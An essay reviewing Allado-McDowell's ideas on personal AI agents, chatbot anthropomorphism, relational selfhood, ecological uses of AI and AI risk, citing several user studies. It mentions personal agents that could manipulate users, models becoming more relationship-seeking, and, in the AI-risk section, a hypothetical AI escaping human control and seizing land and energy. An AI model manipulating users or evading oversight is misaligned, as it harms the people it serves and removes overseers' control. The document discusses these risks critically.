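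Rewording the request can help more. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the answers spread out considerably in the embedding space, though the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. Default output gathers around common answers, as Allado-McDowell says, but mainly because of what people rewarded in training. Users can partly change that output.

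### Personal agents, memory and privacy

A personal agent is an AI system that knows its user and acts for them. Allado-McDowell notes that technology companies had discussed such products for a decade or more before OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Apple announced features that pointed toward them. Allado-McDowell concludes that designers "prefer to solve alignment through personalization". Alignment means getting AI to do what people want, which is difficult because people want different things. A personal agent seems to avoid this difficulty because it needs to suit only one user. An embedding represents that user's interests.

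Such an agent would also make slop less generic by choosing what is relevant to its user. Allado-McDowell calls it a "memetic membrane", a filter between a person and the mass of generated content. But a filter with access to someone's needs and history could easily manipulate that person, and an agent that also acts can make choices for them, automating their agency as well as influencing it. With a feed, the user takes the last step in the four-step loop and can still scroll past a post. An agent that answers a message or renews a subscription may complete the loop before the user sees anything they could resist.

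Personalisation is also an incomplete answer to alignment for simpler reasons. An embedding based on behaviour records what people did, such as scrolling until two in the morning, which may not be what they think is good for them. And an agent can do exactly what its user wants and still harm other people, for instance by helping a landlord turn away tenants unfairly.

Experiments give some support to the worry about manipulation. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), 1,000 people talked to assistants with assigned opinions and personalities. They found assistants that shared their opinions warmer, more competent, more trustworthy and more persuasive, but matching their personality made little difference. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), advice that drew on personal context changed people's decisions. Participants also reported feeling more influenced,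 with the average rising from 4.46 to 5.20, but didn't trust or like the AI any less. They noticed an influence, at least when asked, whereas Allado-McDowell suggests that people may not consciously experience their merging with an agent.

In *Seeing Outside of Ourselves*, a 2023 interview by Lorna McDowell, Allado-McDowell argued that a useful assistant has to understand its user as an individual, like a friend who remembers earlier conversations. Such memories are private, so an assistant that keeps them needs privacy in its basic design. At the time, ChatGPT had no lasting memory and, in Allado-McDowell's view, no reliable way to keep users' input out of future training data.

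They proposed two remedies. One is to run the model on the user's own device, so that the data never leaves it. The other is federated learning, in which each device trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends only the changes to the weights to a server, which combines them. The changes can still reveal something about the data, so engineers often add random noise to them. Federated learning also protects only the data used to improve the model, so it doesn't protect the history that an assistant keeps on a server to answer a user.

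The prediction about memory has held up well. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory in 2024 and let it draw on all of a user's past conversations in 2025, and by late 2026 memory is a normal feature of the major assistants. With permission, these assistants can also search a user's email and files, operate websites, and write and run software over many steps. Privacy has advanced less in the direction Allado-McDowell wanted. Phones and laptops can run smaller models, but the most capable ones still run on companies' servers.

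Memory can also take a different form from the one the essay assumes. ChatGPT's saved memories are notes in ordinary language, which users can read and delete. A user can correct an entry such as "prefers cheap hotels", but has no sensible way to dispute a single number in an embedding.

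## Chatbots, selfhood and the case for designing AI differently

A chatbot that remembers its user and writes "I" can seem like a person. Allado-McDowell calls it "ontological shock" when an encounter with such a system unsettles someone's basic ideas about minds and selves. The 2023 essay describes two reactions. Some people conclude that an AI that talks like a self is one, which Allado-McDowell calls model-as-self. Others conclude that a human self is only a pattern-recognising model, like an AI, a view called self-as-model.

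The essay gives two examples of model-as-self. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine leaked his conversations with a company chatbot that he believed was sentient and deserved protection, and Google fired him. The essay calls the chatbot Meena, but it was LaMDA, Meena's successor. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and suggested he leave his wife. Roose was deeply unsettled but, unlike Lemoine, wrote that the chatbot wasn't sentient. A system can therefore produce the shock without convincing the user that it has a self.

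The essay cites integrated world modeling theory, which the neuroscientist Adam Safron published in 2020, in support of self-as-model. The theory explains consciousness through the brain's model of the world, and Allado-McDowell takes views of this kind to mean that a person is "an uninhabited pattern recognition machine". That overstates the theory. Safron expects consciousness only in systems that model themselves and the world coherently from a point of view, so not every pattern recogniser would qualify. Explaining how a brain produces a self also doesn't show that the self is an illusion.

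### The case against chat

Allado-McDowell argues that chat reinforces both views because a person and a machine take turns speaking, as two people would. They want designers to try other interfaces. On Gropius Bau's podcast, they gave the example of OpenAI's Playground, where a writer could type half a sentence and let the model finish it. A chat window encourages people to give an instruction and receive a finished piece. Completing sentences with the model in a "tight feedback loop" gives the writer many more chances to change direction.

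But sentence completion can also suggest a mind at work. Allado-McDowell wrote *Pharmako-AI* in much this way and still likened it to a conversation. The writer Erik Davis's newsletter, *Burning Shore*, described the book as a close encounter with GPT-3's "oracular para-agency".

Text completion can also influence people, and less visibly than a chatbot's stated opinion, because the completed sentence becomes part of the user's own text. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, about 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The suggestions affected what people wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards.

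Designers can also make a chatbot seem less human without giving up chat. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) compared eight versions of an AI adviser, in which the photo, name and writing style were each either human or machine-like. Of the three cues, writing style mattered most. When the adviser had a human name and photo, human-like writing made it seem about 0.4 standard deviations more human.

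Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 2,400 people in six countries chat with GPT-4o for four or five minutes about everyday subjects such as food. The most humanlike version had a name, an informal style, a varying response speed and a warm manner. People rated it 0.39 points more humanlike on a five-point scale than the plainest version, but no more intelligent or conscious. They also did not trust it with more points in a game with real rewards.

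Longer use may have different effects. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of the same model and had them talk to it briefly every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the model more or less relationship-seeking by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activity or subtracting it. On 100-point scales, people who used the relationship-seeking versions felt 10 points better understood, and 6 points sadder when conversations ended, than people who used the relationship-avoiding versions. They also saw the AI as relatively more like a friend than a tool. Participants' beliefs about AI consciousness in general shifted over the four weeks, so a single short chat may not reveal such a change.

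Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health after four weeks. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, also ran a four-week trial, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers varied whether the chatbot used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether conversations were personal, impersonal or open-ended. None of these variations had a significant effect on outcomes such as loneliness. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but we can't conclude from the trial that heavy use was the cause, because lonely people may also seek out more conversation.

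Users' own needs matter as well, and a different interface wouldn't remove the wish for company that people bring to it. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had 183 people either talk to the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The groups didn't differ significantly in social health. People who wanted more social contact tended to see Replika as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends.

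No trial here compared chat with sentence completion, so Allado-McDowell's specific claim remains untested. Even the voice versions that Fang and colleagues used kept the turn-taking. A survey of 1,100 people in ten countries, which Schimmelpfennig and colleagues ran before their experiment, offers some indirect support. Asked what had made a chatbot seem human or not, 32 percent mentioned the flow of the conversation and 22.5 percent the chatbot's response speed, while fewer than 0.5 percent mentioned consciousness. Flow and speed are both features of turn-taking. A direct test would give people the same model through a chat window and through sentence completion, then ask what they believed about the model and about themselves.

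The study also provides some evidence against Allado-McDowell's suggestion that cultures with animistic traditions, which allow for non-human intelligence, may adapt more easily to machines that present themselves as selves. Japan is a common example of such a culture, but Japanese participants were among those who found the chatbot less humanlike, and one human-like design made them less willing to use it again and less inclined to see it as a friend. This result is tentative because there were only about 100 Japanese participants for each design.

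### Can network mathematics support a view of the self?

Allado-McDowell proposes a relational alternative to both model-as-self and self-as-model. A text has meaning only when somebody reads it. A model produces a chatbot's answer by drawing on millions of texts that people wrote, and a living reader interprets it. Meaning therefore arises between people and models, within a language that existed before either of them. On this view, designers should treat both selves and models as "relational structures in a high-dimensional network of meaning", without equating people with models.

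Part of this has a sound mathematical basis. Rotating an entire embedding space can change every number in every embedding while keeping all the distances the same. A system that compares distances will work exactly as before, because it depends on where items lie relative to each other. But that dependence comes from how the system uses the space, and high dimensionality alone doesn't make anything relational. An estate agent's forty facts about a house, for example, would still describe it if there were no other houses.

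The step from embeddings to people is much weaker. Self-as-model begins with the same fact, that brains and artificial networks can both be described in many dimensions, but reaches a conclusion that Allado-McDowell rejects. Both views are compatible with the mathematics, so the mathematics doesn't establish either one. People learn language, and much of how they understand themselves, from others, so a better argument for the relational self would start with childhood and wouldn't depend on artificial networks.

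The relationship between reader and model is also lopsided. Bookforum observed in its review of *Pharmako-AI* that people read with an implicit faith that they will be better off for letting an author's thoughts into their minds, and that a book half written by a machine upends this faith. The relational view explains how readers can find meaning in the machine's half, but not why they should trust it. It also doesn't answer Lemoine's question of whether a chatbot deserves protection, because a printed book gets meaning from its readers too, and nobody thinks a book can suffer.

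The relational view is more useful as guidance for design. Designers who followed it would favour tools that show where an answer came from, or that let several people work on a text together, over a single character that appears to know everything.

### Designing media for a public purpose

Allado-McDowell's proposal goes beyond interfaces. In the essay, Allado-McDowell questions whether a "product and market-driven approach" is sufficient at a time of social unrest, climate change, extinctions and poor mental health, and calls for neural media that produce "subjects and outcomes capable of addressing the crises at hand". "Subjects" here means people with a certain understanding of themselves. In a lecture on the same theme, Allado-McDowell said that the ideas of selfhood that AI reinforces can limit or improve people's ability to solve collective problems.

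There is good evidence for doubting the market. Companies often train models on people's reactions to brief exchanges, and Kirk and colleagues found that first reactions can mislead. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the ones that avoided relationships, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, while attachment had grown. The researchers also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour had increased by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. If developers rely on first impressions, they may keep making models more relationship-seeking, even though people soon enjoy such models less and find them harder to leave.

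That is a case for testing products over longer periods and correcting harmful designs. Allado-McDowell has a more ambitious aim, which is to design media that produce a particular kind of person. An obvious objection is that this is social engineering. Allado-McDowell concedes that the idea "might seem dystopian", but replies that much of modern media already comes from such an effort, the wartime work of the Committee for National Morale and its allies.

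The precedent shows that people have tried this before, but not that it worked or that they had the right to do it. A visitor could leave a wartime exhibition after an hour, whereas someone may use an AI assistant throughout their work and private life. If today's media descend from the wartime project, as the essay claims, that project is partly responsible for the social unrest that the new effort is supposed to address.

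A stronger reply for Allado-McDowell would be that commercial design already shapes people, so leaving it alone is also a choice. But this makes it more urgent to settle who decides, a question Allado-McDowell asks in the essay but doesn't answer. Public preferences don't settle it easily. In the ten-country survey, 76 percent of participants wanted AI to be more humanlike than the chatbot they had just used, while Allado-McDowell wants designers to move away from interfaces that make AI seem like a person. The same humanlike features raised reported trust in Brazil and lowered it in Japan, so one design could have opposite effects in different countries.

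In *Silicon Valley Bible*, an essay for the art magazine Outland, Marraccini attacks the idea that inner change can solve material problems. In Marraccini's reading, the three books written with GPT-3 offer personal transformation as an answer to other people's suffering. Marraccini also argues that the books neglect the writers whose work went into the model's training data, and that they use Indigenous characters as mouthpieces instead of addressing who profits while the rainforest burns.

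The objection applies to the essays too, though less strongly. The 2025 essay mentions the ownership of AI systems and their training data in its first paragraph, then turns to identity. Allado-McDowell discussed corporate competition and public policy in the Long Now talk, but still needs to explain how producing better "subjects" would change the ownership, laws and incentives that help cause the crises.

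### Turning AI toward other species

Allado-McDowell's most specific idea about what neural media should do is that it should direct people's attention beyond humans. In the McDowell interview, they called AI a "cognitive magnifier" and said that people who point it at themselves will only get more of themselves. Allado-McDowell would rather point it at other species and the Earth. People could then see themselves as occupying one position among many in a latent space that also contains whales, forests and weather.

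The Long Now talk named several starting points. Project CETI records sperm whales and applies machine learning to their sounds. The Society for the Protection of Underground Networks (SPUN) maps the fungi that connect with plant roots. NASA has models that interpret satellite images of the Earth.

Two of these projects have produced substantial results. In 2024, researchers working with Project CETI published an analysis of 8,719 codas, the short bursts of clicks that sperm whales exchange. They found that whales vary the rhythm and tempo of a coda, stretch or shorten it to match one another and sometimes add an extra click. This gives the whales a much larger repertoire than earlier lists of codas suggested, but the analysis didn't establish what any coda means. In 2025, SPUN and its partners used machine learning and more than 2.8 billion DNA sequences to predict where underground fungi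 are most diverse. Less than 10 percent of the most diverse areas were on protected land.

These are scientific achievements, but neither project was designed to test whether its findings change how people see themselves. It is also unclear how far a multispecies latent space would be free of a human point of view, since people choose which animals to record, which features to measure and what the model should learn to predict. A whale's position in such a space shows how its clicks compare with others on those measures, but little about how the whale experiences the sea.

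Models that sense the whole planet could make people acknowledge the ecosystems they depend on, but Allado-McDowell warns in the 2025 essay that they could also lead to "total capture of terrestrial space". For example, a map of rare trees could help rangers protect them or loggers find them. Energy use is another concern, since companies have been setting aside their sustainability goals to power AI. Allado-McDowell concludes that society has to decide which uses of computing deserve priority. Adding ecological projects wouldn't reduce total energy use unless other computing stopped.

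The most serious difficulty is that the essay itself calls climate change and the loss of species "crises not of information but of coordination". If so, better sensing shouldn't be expected to solve them. Governments would still have to protect the unprotected land that SPUN's map identifies. Allado-McDowell answers that if people saw themselves as one species among many, the assumptions that stop them from acting together might change. That is possible, but large numbers of people would have to use such models, change their sense of self as a result and then cooperate across countries with conflicting interests.

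Sensing can help coordination more directly when an institution is ready to use it. In 2004, Brazil began using satellite alerts to send inspectors to illegal clearings in the Amazon, and deforestation fell sharply over the following years, partly because enforcement improved. It rose again after 2019, when the government weakened enforcement, even though satellites still detected the clearings. The talk also mentioned efforts to give forests legal personhood, as in Ecuador. Such laws address the coordination problem more directly than a change in people's self-image does, if courts and governments enforce them.

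### Present extinctions and the risk of human extinction

These ecological concerns also shape Allado-McDowell's view of AI safety. In the 2023 McDowell interview, they said that discussions of AI risk had paid too little attention to psychological effects. They called the debate about human extinction "almost hysterical" and contrasted that hypothetical event with the extinctions already happening to other species. They argued that AI should first of all help address those existing extinctions.

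The complaint about psychology is somewhat weaker now. Kirk's team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, and OpenAI staff worked on the trial by Fang and colleagues. Both studies were published in 2025.

People who give priority to catastrophic risk would dispute the comparison with present extinctions. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". One common argument for this comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. He thought the difference between a war that kills 99 percent of humanity and one that kills everyone was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only killing everyone also prevents all future generations. On that reasoning, even a small chance of extinction deserves great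 effort to prevent. Society also couldn't learn from extinction and try again, so it has to act while the danger is still hypothetical.

How persuasive this argument is depends partly on the probability of an AI catastrophe, which nobody can measure well, although AI has become much more capable since the interview. It also depends on how much the loss of other species matters. Allado-McDowell can point out that their extinction is just as irreversible and is certainly happening. But the two concerns don't always compete. An AI system that escaped human control and took over land and energy would probably destroy forests too, and people can protect forests while also testing AI systems for dangerous abilities. The concerns compete mainly for money, political attention and skilled people, and Allado-McDowell offers no way to divide these in the interview beyond judging that the ecological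 crisis comes first.

### AI as a pharmakon

Allado-McDowell neither rejects AI nor trusts it, and describes it with the Greek word *pharmakon*, a substance that can be poison or cure. The word also gave *Pharmako-AI* its title, and *Play with AI* (2023), Allado-McDowell's article for MoMA's magazine, appeared with a question about what a healing AI might be. On the Gropius Bau podcast, they explained that the decision to use AI depends on "where, when, how and how much" and isn't a simple yes or no. An invented climate disaster does no harm in a novel but would be dangerous in a news report, and a false answer matters more when it concerns medicine or a power station.

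The experiment by Kirk and colleagues tests the idea of a dose almost literally, because its five chatbot versions differed only in how relationship-seeking they were. Attachment was highest at a moderate level, so toning down an extremely affectionate chatbot could make users more attached to it. Designers would need to measure the effect of each dose instead of assuming that less is safer.

Allado-McDowell suggests that art lets people take more of the poison at less risk, but their own experience complicates this. In their reply to Kuo and Lee's (2024) survey of artists, *A Questionnaire on Art and Machine Learning*, they described a ceremony with psychoactive plants after "obsessive hours" of making pictures in Midjourney. Their visions had never resembled any art before, but now they appeared in rectangular frames, in muted colours, with garbled lettering like that of early image generators.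 Allado-McDowell felt shocked and a little guilty, and wondered whether they had corrupted themselves.

One person's visions are weak evidence about anyone else, and the plants may have contributed as much as the pictures did. But Allado-McDowell still felt that Midjourney had changed how they imagined things, even though it was not involved in anything as risky as medicine or infrastructure. They compare the problem to what users of psychedelics call "set and setting", the state of mind and the surroundings in which someone takes a drug.
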